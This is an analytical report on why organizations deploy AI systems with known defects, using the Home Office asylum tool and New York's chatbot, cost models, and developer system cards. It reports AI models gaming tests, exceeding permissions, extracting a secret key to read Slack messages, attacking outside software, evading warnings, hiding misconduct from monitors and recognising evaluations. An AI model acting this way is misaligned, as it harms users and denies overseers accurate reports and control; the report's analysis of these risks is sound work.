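# Organizations that deploy AI despite known defects, and how their tolerance shapes developers' investment in alignment

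## What it means to deploy AI with a known defect

Companies and public bodies often deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they know make a particular kind of mistake. They do so because they expect the savings or better results to outweigh the losses. Their tolerance for these mistakes influences which defects developers consider worth fixing, and many of the mistakes affect people who had no say in the purchase.

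The Home Office, the ministry that decides British asylum claims, provides a well-documented example of deploying AI with a known defect. In 2024 it tried out a program that uses a large language model (an AI system that generates text) to summarize interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster than colleagues without it, or in 32% less time, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or left information out. The department repeated the 9% figure in an answer published on Parallel Parliament before the rollout. The tool went into service on 27 April 2026, according to an answer the minister Alex Norris gave Parliament the next day, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

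### From the model to the person it affects

Cases like this involve three parties. The developer trains a model and supplies it to others. The deployer, or buyer, uses an AI system in its own work or services. A third party is someone the system affects who neither sells nor buys it, such as a suspect, a patient or a benefit claimant.

In the asylum case, the deployer is the Home Office and the third parties are the claimants. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the ministry accesses through Microsoft's cloud. If so, OpenAI is the developer, but *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that no published government document names the model. Claimants do not learn that AI has summarized their interview.

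To turn a model into a product, someone has to write its standing instructions, choose what it reads and decide who checks its output, and each of these steps can introduce a defect or make one worse. For instance, the designers of the asylum tool left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence in a summary therefore had to search the transcript for its source, a problem that improving GPT-4o would not have fixed.

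Deployment also involves more than one decision maker within an organization. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector to separate an organization's choice to buy a tool from an individual's choice to consult it. The people who saw the test results and the people who use the tool may know quite different things about it.

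### The defects, and which of them are alignment failures

A known defect is a recurring failure that someone has measured, disclosed or seen before or during a system's use. Six kinds matter most here.

Language models make false statements as fluently as true ones, and content they make up is called hallucination. Employers who followed the answers of New York City's chatbot for business owners would have illegally taken a cut of their workers' tips, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A system has unequal error rates when it is wrong more often about members of one group than another, as has happened with British police forces' face-search software. Prompt injection is hostile text that a model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text,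 so a command that an attacker plants in an email can pass for one from the user.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement, means that a model endorses what the user seems to believe, even when the user is wrong. A model asked to make a program pass its tests can game them by rewriting the test or hard-coding the expected answer, without fixing the fault. A model acting as an agent that can send messages or change files can take actions that nobody authorized, such as deleting records it only had permission to tidy.

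Alignment means getting a system to act as the people responsible for it intend. As a rough test, a system is misaligned if it had the ability and information to do the right thing but its training steered it elsewhere, and unreliable if it lacked either. By this test, gaming tests, excessive agreement and unauthorized actions are usually alignment failures. Unequal error rates are mostly unreliability, at least where the cause is a shortage of training examples from one group. Prompt injection fits neither label well, because the model follows instructions competently and fails only to tell whose instructions count. False statements can be either, because a model may not have the answer, or its training may have rewarded confident guessing over admitting ignorance.

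Researchers draw the line between unreliability and misalignment in different places. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgments of 272 experts, a comment under "lack of capability or robustness" groups hallucination with brittleness, which classes it as unreliability. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), by contrast, uses the term "trait misalignment" for workplace AI that lacks the traits its task needs, even where the developers had the right aim and the technology fell short.

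People also disagree about whose intention determines whether a behavior is a defect. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that models given a single sentence naming profitability as the primary objective, with no instruction to discount risk, dismissed safety concerns more often in borderline cases. Milder wordings such as "sound business judgment" had the same effect. The paper considers this an alignment failure rather than obedience, because organizations that set such a goal do not intend to have warnings dismissed and would not endorse it. That seems right for a company that wants to hear the warnings. If a company is content to have them played down, the model is doing what the company wants, and the behavior is a failure only from the standpoint of the people harmed by the ignored risk.

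A broad definition of alignment is practical for a study of buyers. Under this definition, an alignment property is any feature of a model's behavior that makes it act as intended, such as truthfulness, following instructions, staying within permissions or treating groups equally. A buyer can seldom tell whether a wrong answer came from lack of ability or from training toward the wrong target, and loses the same amount either way. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because greater capability should fix many errors caused by lack of ability but won't necessarily fix those caused by training.

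### What the deployer knows

Deployers have one of four levels of knowledge about a defect: some have measurements of it in the system they deploy, some know only that such systems make errors, some have chosen not to test, and some are unaware of it without having avoided finding out.

Specialists measured the Home Office's 9% by reading every summary in the pilot, and the figure applies only to that tool on that kind of document. Worry about hallucinations and opaque models was widespread among the people Yu and Talwalkar interviewed, but general worry doesn't provide an error rate. A deployer that knows only that language models sometimes invent things cannot tell whether to expect one bad summary in ten or one in a thousand, and so has little to weigh against the savings.

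The legal doctrine of wilful blindness covers an extreme form of the choice not to test. As *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes it, a firm must be aware of a high probability that something is true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In the paper's example, a senior manager orders the compliance team to run no new screens until the next scheduled audit, and the firm turns out to have processed transactions under sanctions. The screens were available and easy to run, so the order not to run them is evidence of wilful blindness. Many choices not to test are less damning. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the older studies, many participants had never tested for unfair outcomes, and some had been ordered to respond to public calamities rather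 than look for harmful biases. The newer studies also report shortages of time, money and staff, although since 2023 many practitioners have reported established testing procedures. A team that skips a test to meet a launch date has chosen not to know the result, but it may have had no particular reason to expect a bad one.

Honest ignorance includes both defects that nobody has found yet and defects that people lack the skill to find. More than 120 studies in the review describe practitioners without enough expertise. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although other columns can carry much the same information. Others ran every fairness measure in a software kit without understanding them. Such a team may sincerely believe its system is fair. Most of this evidence comes from people who build AI systems, so it applies to buyers only indirectly.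 But there is little reason to think the average buyer is better equipped.

### Acceptance, refusal and mitigation

Knowing acceptance means deploying a system, or keeping it in use, with a specific defect that the deployer knows about. The Home Office's decision fits this definition, and so does New York's in 2024. Days after reporters exposed errors in the city's chatbot, Mayor Eric Adams conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to the Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). General awareness of defects is not enough, because the deployer must know of a specific one. A deployer that chose not to test also falls outside the definition, although it may deserve more blame than one that measured its error rate and published it.

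Some organizations refuse to deploy AI that they know is defective. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), citing a Reuters report, describes how Amazon tried to automate part of its hiring with machine learning, found in testing that the tool reproduced the technology industry's bias against women, and scrapped it. Amazon knew about its tool's defect as well as the Home Office knew about its own, but made the opposite decision.

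Mitigation is anything a deployer does to reduce the frequency or damage of errors, such as human review, restricted use or its own testing. A deployer can mitigate a defect while still accepting it, because the defect stays in the system. New York City added a disclaimer to its chatbot telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer. The disclaimer left business owners to check the answers themselves, although they had turned to the bot because the rules were hard to look up. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had the bot taken down in February 2026, calling it "functionally unusable" and counting it among the city's possible savings.

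The Home Office changed how it guards against faulty summaries between the pilot and the rollout. In the pilot, specialists read all the summaries before any caseworker did and withdrew the faulty ones. Since the rollout, the main safeguard has been that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Open Rights Group found that experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Illingworth, citing a freedom-of-information release, reports 203 checks since the rollout, of which 45 (22%) failed.

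That is more than double the pilot's rate, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The pilot counted summaries with errors or missing information. Under the later marking form, a summary fails if it is no use as an introduction to the case or scores badly on factual consistency, but leaving out the most important facts cannot by itself make it fail. The later test is therefore more lenient on omissions, which makes the rise harder to attribute to the change in marking. It is unclear how the Home Office picked the 203, and a sample that leaned toward doubtful summaries would overstate the problem.

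Illingworth also argues that the safeguard reduces the benefit, because the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript. A caseworker who still reads every page should save less time. The objection is reasonable, but users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that oriented them in the case, which could help them read the full transcript faster.

### Flawed compared with what

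A system's defect rate is hard to judge without comparing it to the process the system replaces. Asylum casework was already going badly before the AI summary tool was introduced. The blog post *A quick one from me on the stats* cites the Home Office's own figure of 52% for the quality of its asylum decisions in 2023/24. According to EIN's summary of their findings, inspectors described a management focus on productivity, compressed training and limited quality checks, with decision-makers leaving at a rate of 42.2% a year. A tool that gets 9% of summaries wrong could still be an improvement on tired, new staff who have to read 50 pages themselves.

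Reviewers in the pilot sampled decisions from caseworkers with and without the tool and found that a similar proportion met the standard in both groups. But the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the result shows only that good summaries did not harm decisions. The pilot did not test what happens when a faulty summary reaches a caseworker, which has been the situation since April 2026. It also did not measure how often caseworkers without the tool miss or garble a fact in a long transcript, which is the human error rate to compare with the 9%.

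Comparing AI with humans also involves more than error rates. A public-sector worker interviewed by Yu and Talwalkar pointed out that humans make mistakes too, but that their mistakes can usually be explained, for example by a lack of due diligence, while an algorithm's are harder to explain. Scale is another difference. Illingworth cites a figure of about 17,500 Home Office cases a month. If each produced one summary, a 9% error rate would mean nearly 1,600 faulty summaries a month, all from the same source and perhaps with the same blind spots. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, arguing that a single failure can spread to many systems or interactions, so making individual failures rare does not resolve the problem. The paper acknowledges the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough in practice.

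van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the premise that full alignment is impossible and ask when the remainder is tolerable. They write about autonomous robots, and their model is a playground: no design stops every fall, but builders can limit the height and soften the ground. The risk that remains is acceptable, in their view, when it is limited and justified and when its assessment stays open to revision. By that standard accepting a known defect can be perfectly reasonable, and it becomes less so when the deployer stops looking at the error rate.

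### What buyers will pay for

Each of these decisions reflects a risk tolerance, the expected loss that a deployer will accept in return for a given benefit. How deployers weigh errors against savings matters to developers because it shapes alignment demand, which is what deployers will pay, or insist on, to get more of a given alignment property.

Customer demand can change products. American employers are legally responsible for discriminatory hiring, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes vendors of screening tools that held their products to the "four-fifths rule", under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. Employers could legally have defended a larger gap by showing that the test was valid, but the vendors kept to the rule anyway, possibly because their customers disliked legal risk. Deng and colleagues report that explainability,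 the work of making a model's outputs understandable, similarly gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it.

In both examples the buyer had its own reason to care about the defect. Buyers often have no such reason, because part of the damage is external harm, which falls on third parties and costs the deployer nothing. When a bad summary harms a claimant's case, the Home Office does not pay for the harm, and the claimant has no contract with OpenAI. Developers may have little commercial reason to remove known defects if deployers accept them because the losses are small or fall on others, but deployers who bear the losses themselves may fund better alignment. Evidence on prices, contracts, incidents and law is needed to determine which of these happens, for which alignment properties, and what protects third parties where buyers' interests do not.

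## How a deployer weighs errors against savings

A deployer that counts only its own costs gains from an AI system when the saving exceeds the extra errors multiplied by its own loss per error, plus the cost of mitigation. In symbols, it should deploy when

S > E × L + M

Here S is the yearly saving, E is the number of errors left after mitigation minus the number the old process made, L is the deployer's own loss from each error, and M is its spending on mitigation. Mitigation can pay for itself by lowering E. If the AI makes fewer errors than the staff it replaces, E is negative, which is another reason to deploy.

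A deployer can manage without an exact figure for L if it works out the loss per error at which the AI's errors cancel its savings, then judges whether its real loss is higher or lower. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and computes it for an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% got the answer right, compared with 84.5%. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred tasks, which puts the break-even defect cost at about 47 minutes. Using it saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

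### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm answers 1 million customer queries a year. Staff cost $4 per query and an AI system costs $0.50, so switching saves $3.5 million a year. Staff get 2% of answers wrong and the AI gets 5% wrong, so switching also adds 30,000 errors a year. Each error costs the firm $40 and the customer $100.

The extra errors cost the firm $1.2 million, so it still gains $2.3 million by switching. They cost customers $3 million, so the firm and its customers together lose $0.7 million. Switching breaks even when each error causes a loss of about $117. The firm's own loss per error is well below that, but the combined loss is $140, so the firm deploys a system that does more harm than good.

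Suppose the developer could cut the AI's error rate to 3%. This would avoid 20,000 errors, which is worth $0.8 million to the firm and $2.8 million to the firm and its customers together. The $2 million difference is the value to customers, and it is the shortfall in alignment demand. If the improvement costs the developer $1.5 million, it is worth making, but the firm will not pay for it because its own benefit is only $0.8 million.

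The firm could instead pay reviewers $1 million to read every answer. If they caught half of the 50,000 errors, the firm would avoid $1 million in losses and break even, so it has no financial reason to hire them, even though its customers would be $2.5 million better off.

| Option, compared with keeping the staff | Extra errors a year | Firm | Customers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with 5% errors | 30,000 | +$2.3 million | −$3.0 million | −$0.7 million |
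| AI with 3% errors, before paying for the improvement | 10,000 | +$3.1 million | −$1.0 million | +$2.1 million |
| AI with 5% errors and human review | 5,000 | +$2.3 million | −$0.5 million | +$1.8 million |

The firm's own losses still give it some reason to pay for accuracy. It pays 50 cents a query now and should be willing to pay up to 80 cents more for the 3% version. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, find that even small losses can justify a better model. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on hard mathematics questions. When speed didn't matter, the reasoning models were worth their higher price once a mistake cost more than one cent. When each minute of delay cost $10, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake. They advise most businesses to buy the most powerful model available.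 The shortfall therefore matters more for improvements that are expensive to develop than for the choice among models already on sale.

A deployer's estimate of what an error costs depends on which losses it counts. Zellinger and Thomson use malpractice suits to estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis. They take an average payout of about $500,000 and calculate that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives $333 per error. The inputs are rough, but the larger problem is that the figure covers only the provider's legal costs. A patient with a missed cancer loses far more than $333, so a hospital that used this number would ignore most of the harm.

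### How well human review catches errors

The example assumed that reviewers catch half the errors. Deployers depend heavily on such review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation.

Studies differ widely on how many AI errors human reviewers catch. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes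 from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Part of the difference probably comes from what reviewers expect. They have no reason to relax when speech-recognition drafts contain that many errors, but people check a usually reliable system less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up such trust. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and its errors were frequent, so a hospital should not expect these exact numbers, but the experiment suggests that expertise only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong ratings.

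Lijo produced a similar effect in an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate in its instructions, it let none through. Warning it to treat the stated track record as unverified did not help.

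Better models may not reduce the errors that get past a reviewer. Lijo works out how much checking is worthwhile when finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it does as much harm as losing 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a well-informed reviewer responds to a more accurate model by checking less, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. The deployer gets faster work, but its customers see just as many mistakes until the model's error rate falls below that threshold. The exact result relies on a simple assumption about how searching turns up errors, and it weakens under other assumptions.

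A deployer has less reason to check drafts when others bear part of the harm from errors. If it bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, then by the same formula checking is worthwhile for the deployer only when more than 10% of drafts are wrong. A firm can therefore stop reviewing long before its customers would want it to.

Omissions are especially hard for both human and AI reviewers to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't in the text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best method for checking AI-written clinical notes listed the facts in the consultation transcript and looked for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

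Review also limits the saving. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an output. As Lijo notes, a business whose experts review every output can therefore work at most about 3.7 times faster, even with a perfect model that answers instantly. OpenAI's claim of a roughly hundredfold gain counted only the model's time. Sometimes the saving disappears. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts could add to clinicians' editing work.

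Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems that differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer that compares only accuracy would miss this difference in the cost of review.

Finally, a reviewer can overrule an AI that was right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Keeping a human in charge lost most of that improvement, although written cases leave out much of what a physician does.

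### Managers, rivals and rare losses

The decision rule assumes that a deployer is a single decision maker with one set of accounts, but savings and losses often appear in different departments' budgets. Suppose that in the invented firm, the customer service department keeps the $3.5 million saving and the complaints department pays for the errors. The customer service manager then has no financial reason to pay anything for the 3% version, although it is worth $0.8 million to the firm.

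Split incentives can also make people too reluctant to use AI. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and colleagues sort their interviewees' reasons for using or avoiding AI into four groups: professional background, perceptions of the AI, personal consequences, and effects on others. Personal liability mattered a great deal in medicine. One interviewee said that a clinician who carries expensive malpractice insurance wouldn't want to take direction from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away." A hospital may want AI so that each doctor can see more patients, while the doctor bears much of the risk from a mistake. Another interviewee thought judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could hurt their chances of reelection.

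The interviewees were more comfortable with AI in administrative work, where mistakes do little harm, and with outputs that they could check at once. One gave the example of a spreadsheet formula, which doesn't work if the AI gets it wrong. Tools that search and organize documents had caught on in journalism, law and the public sector but seldom in medicine, where participants doubted the tools' added value and worried about liability. With only 16 participants, two of them from law, the study is better evidence of what reasons people have than of how common each reason is.

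Managers also face pressure to show results. Deloitte surveyed 200 chief financial officers in 2026, and 59% said their biggest governance challenge was balancing pressure to deploy AI quickly against managing its risks. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don’t deliver on AI may face job risks* reports that 74% of 600 chief information officers feared for their jobs if AI brought no measurable gains. Dataiku, which sells AI software, ran that survey with the Harris Poll. This pressure gives this year's savings more weight than losses that may come later. It has limits, though, since 85% of the same information officers said that being unable to explain AI outcomes had already delayed or stopped projects.

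If rivals have already adopted AI and cut their prices, a firm that refuses to deploy it will earn less than before, so the firm should compare deployment with that lower profit. Suppose refusal would cost the invented firm $1 million in lost business. The benefit of deploying then rises to $4.5 million, and the break-even loss per error rises from $117 to $150. The firm would now deploy even if it had to pay the full $140 for every error. But the $1 million is business that would otherwise go to its rivals, so keeping it does nothing to offset the harm to customers.

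Rare, large losses are the easiest to leave out of the calculation. If the invented firm has a 1% chance each year of an AI failure that would cost it $200 million, its expected loss is $2 million a year. That nearly cancels the $2.3 million gain, but the firm has a 95% chance of going five years without such a failure. If the firm is worth only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so it has reason to count the expected loss as $0.5 million a year and leave the rest to its creditors and victims.

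Testing cannot easily show how rare a failure is. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule to AI. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur below a given rate, a deployer must run about three divided by that rate checks and find no errors. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 error-free checks on the same kind of task. Few deployers will pay for that many, so they may never account for a defect that is both rare and ruinous.

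### Adopting AI before its harms are known

To apply the decision rule, a deployer needs an estimate of the harm, but there may be no such estimate for a new technology. Economists disagree about whether the lack of an estimate is a reason to delay deployment.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can replace an old technology with a more productive one, sector by sector. The new technology might lead to a disaster, after which some sectors would be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the resulting damage and lost output. As time passes without a disaster, one seems less likely, and more sectors should adopt.

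In one illustration by Acemoglu and Lensman, full adoption of a new technology takes about 40 years. They assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. They add that even a small chance of large, irreversible damage justifies a longer wait.

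Private firms in the model apply the same test but count only their own share of the damage. As in the $40 and $140 example, this leads them to adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors where firms would lose least from a disaster may not be those where society would lose least. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the harms.

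Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about the danger arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans examines the case where people learn about harms only by using AI. Using it then has a second benefit, because people learn from it whether to continue.

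Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period. The expected result in the first period is a loss of 0.2, so a deployer who could learn nothing from using it would not adopt. But full use in the first period reveals whether the damage is real. The deployer stops if it is, and otherwise, with a 60% chance, gains another 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is 0.4, so adoption is worth the initial risk.

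The argument assumes that adoption can be reversed. Gans finds that when it can't, optimists should slow down, while people who are mildly pessimistic may still want to adopt on a small scale to learn more. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, there is no need to adopt to learn, and irreversibility is again a reason to delay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

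Gans writes about a planner who wants the best outcome for society and notices harm when it occurs. A firm has less reason to look for harm to other people, and it may not act on what it finds. The Home Office has checked only a tiny share of its summaries since the rollout. New York learned of its chatbot's errors in 2024 and could have switched it off at any time, but kept it running until 2026. So for known defects, Gans's case for moving quickly holds only where someone keeps measuring the errors and has the power and a reason to withdraw the system.

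### The case for accepting the errors

Accepting a known defect is easiest to defend when the AI makes fewer errors than the people it replaces. If the invented firm's AI had an error rate of 1%, it would give 10,000 wrong answers a year, half the 20,000 that staff would have given. The firm would gain $3.9 million and its customers $1 million, so rejecting the system because of its known errors would leave both worse off.

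*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical language model, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists judged that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, but they caught most of these, and those using AMIE made fewer errors overall. A hospital that refused the model because of its hallucinations would have had more errors. The paper still describes using such models without a doctor as premature.

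An AI can halve mistakes overall while doubling them for one group of patients, and that group would have reason to object. A deployer that justifies using an AI by its lower error rate therefore needs the rate for each group as well as the average.

AI can also serve people who previously had no service. Suppose the invented firm's phone lines are so busy that some customers never get through, and the AI, with its 5% error rate, answers their calls. Since a wrong answer costs a customer $100, these customers benefit on average if a correct answer is worth more than about $5.30 to them. The firm saves no staff costs on these calls, because no staff were answering them. Yu and colleagues' interviewees mentioned similar benefits, such as cheaper legal work for clients and medical text that AI rewrites at a patient's reading level.

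That argument assumes a wrong answer is not much worse than no answer. An employer who took workers' tips on the advice of New York's chatbot would have broken the law, but might have left the tips alone if the chatbot had given no answer.

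## How buyers learn about defects before they deploy

The deployment rule in the previous section, S > E × L + M, only helps a buyer that can estimate E, the extra errors a system will make. Before deployment, most of the evidence comes from the companies that want the sale. A developer tests its model and publishes some of the results. Many deployers buy a finished product from a vendor, which often builds it on another company's model and may then know little more about that model than its customers do.

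### What a system card admits

Developers publish test results for their models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026. OpenAI found Astra safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most tests, but also reported remaining defects.

| Defect | Astra's result (Sol's in brackets) | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys hostile text in the material it reads | An attack works within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time (27.0%) | Keep agents that read outside text away from sensitive data |
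| Causes unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 3.0% (8.0%) with default instructions | Limit what the agent can read, send and buy |
| Looks for a way around a warning | 19% of runs (64%) | Use barriers that block the action |
| Does something in coding work that users would strongly object to | 0.063% of tasks (0.135%) | Keep passwords and administrator rights out of reach |
| Makes false statements | Fewer than Sol, on conversations chosen because users had reported errors | Measure the rate on its own material |
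| Shows signs in its reasoning that it suspects a test | 9.6% of replayed coding tasks (2.8%) | Very little |
| Reveals less of its misconduct in its written reasoning | Substantially worse than earlier models | Monitor the agent's actions as well |

Few of these figures predict failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI designed many of the tests to provoke failures and ran several without the finished product's safeguards. It warns, for example, that the hallucination results don't measure how often users will see a false statement. A buyer can learn from that test that Astra is more truthful than Sol, but can't use it to estimate E.

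The office test is more useful because OpenAI reports each type of failure separately. By default, Astra receives a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. Adding the policy reduced unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. The default settings therefore give a company some protection against unwanted purchases, but to prevent leaks it has to restrict the agent's access to data.

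For the coding figure, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff and had an automated monitor flag bad conduct. The monitor raised 34 serious flags on Astra, about one per 1,600 tasks. In one case, a user wanted help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A firm that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks a month would expect about six such flags a month. OpenAI cautions that the results may not apply to outside customers, whose work differs from its staff's.

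The card reports a practical finding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Few buyers will run hacking challenges, but any buyer can easily write down what an agent must not touch.

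Buyers can do much less about a model that recognizes tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behavior. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the published failure rates are too low, and a buyer has no way to correct them.

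Buyers can plan around some defects even when the developer doesn't disclose how often they occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that the model's safeguards will keep blocking some harmless requests in areas such as cybersecurity, so a security firm can keep a second tool available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a passage from the newer card about Mythos 5.2's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in exercises with scientists. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A research laboratory that reads this knows to have an expert judge novelty, though it can't tell how often the expert will disagree with the model.

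Buyers also need to keep reading the developer's safety documents after they buy. On 22 September, 19 days after the card first appeared, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several later documents, including October updates for related models.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models, including how they build a model, what data and computing power they use, and what happens after release, such as its effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarizes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Scores were lower on data, computing power and effects after release.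 Buyers can usually find out how to access a model, but they find less about its limitations.

The index measures openness rather than quality, so a developer that discloses many defects could outscore one with a better model. The average can also change when the index covers different companies or uses different questions, so the fall doesn't prove that every developer became more secretive. Patchy safety results may matter more to a buyer comparing products. Help Net Security notes that developers routinely publish scores for reasoning and coding, but report tests of bias, harmful output and misuse for fewer models and in no consistent format. A buyer may therefore be unable to compare two models on the defect it cares about, even when it can rank them by ability.

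### What vendors tell public buyers

Governments buy most of their AI from vendors, so they can ask about defects before they sign. More than 300 public bodies in the United States use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, introduced the form so that agencies could judge whether a system was safe and suited their needs.

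For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers scored each form from one to three on several topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning full marks. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score.

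Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though eighteen of them referred to some measure of performance. Vendors that did give a number often didn't describe the test behind it, as when one reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, which makes it hard to compare products. Another vendor answered the performance question by saying that its tool cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%, which helps a buyer estimate S, the saving, but not E.

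This is partly because vendors treat the form as advertising. The coalition keeps the forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors also feared that competitors would use public-records requests to obtain their methods. Making the form confidential wouldn't help other vendors, who couldn't answer because they had built their product on a model such as GPT-4 and had no access to information about its training.

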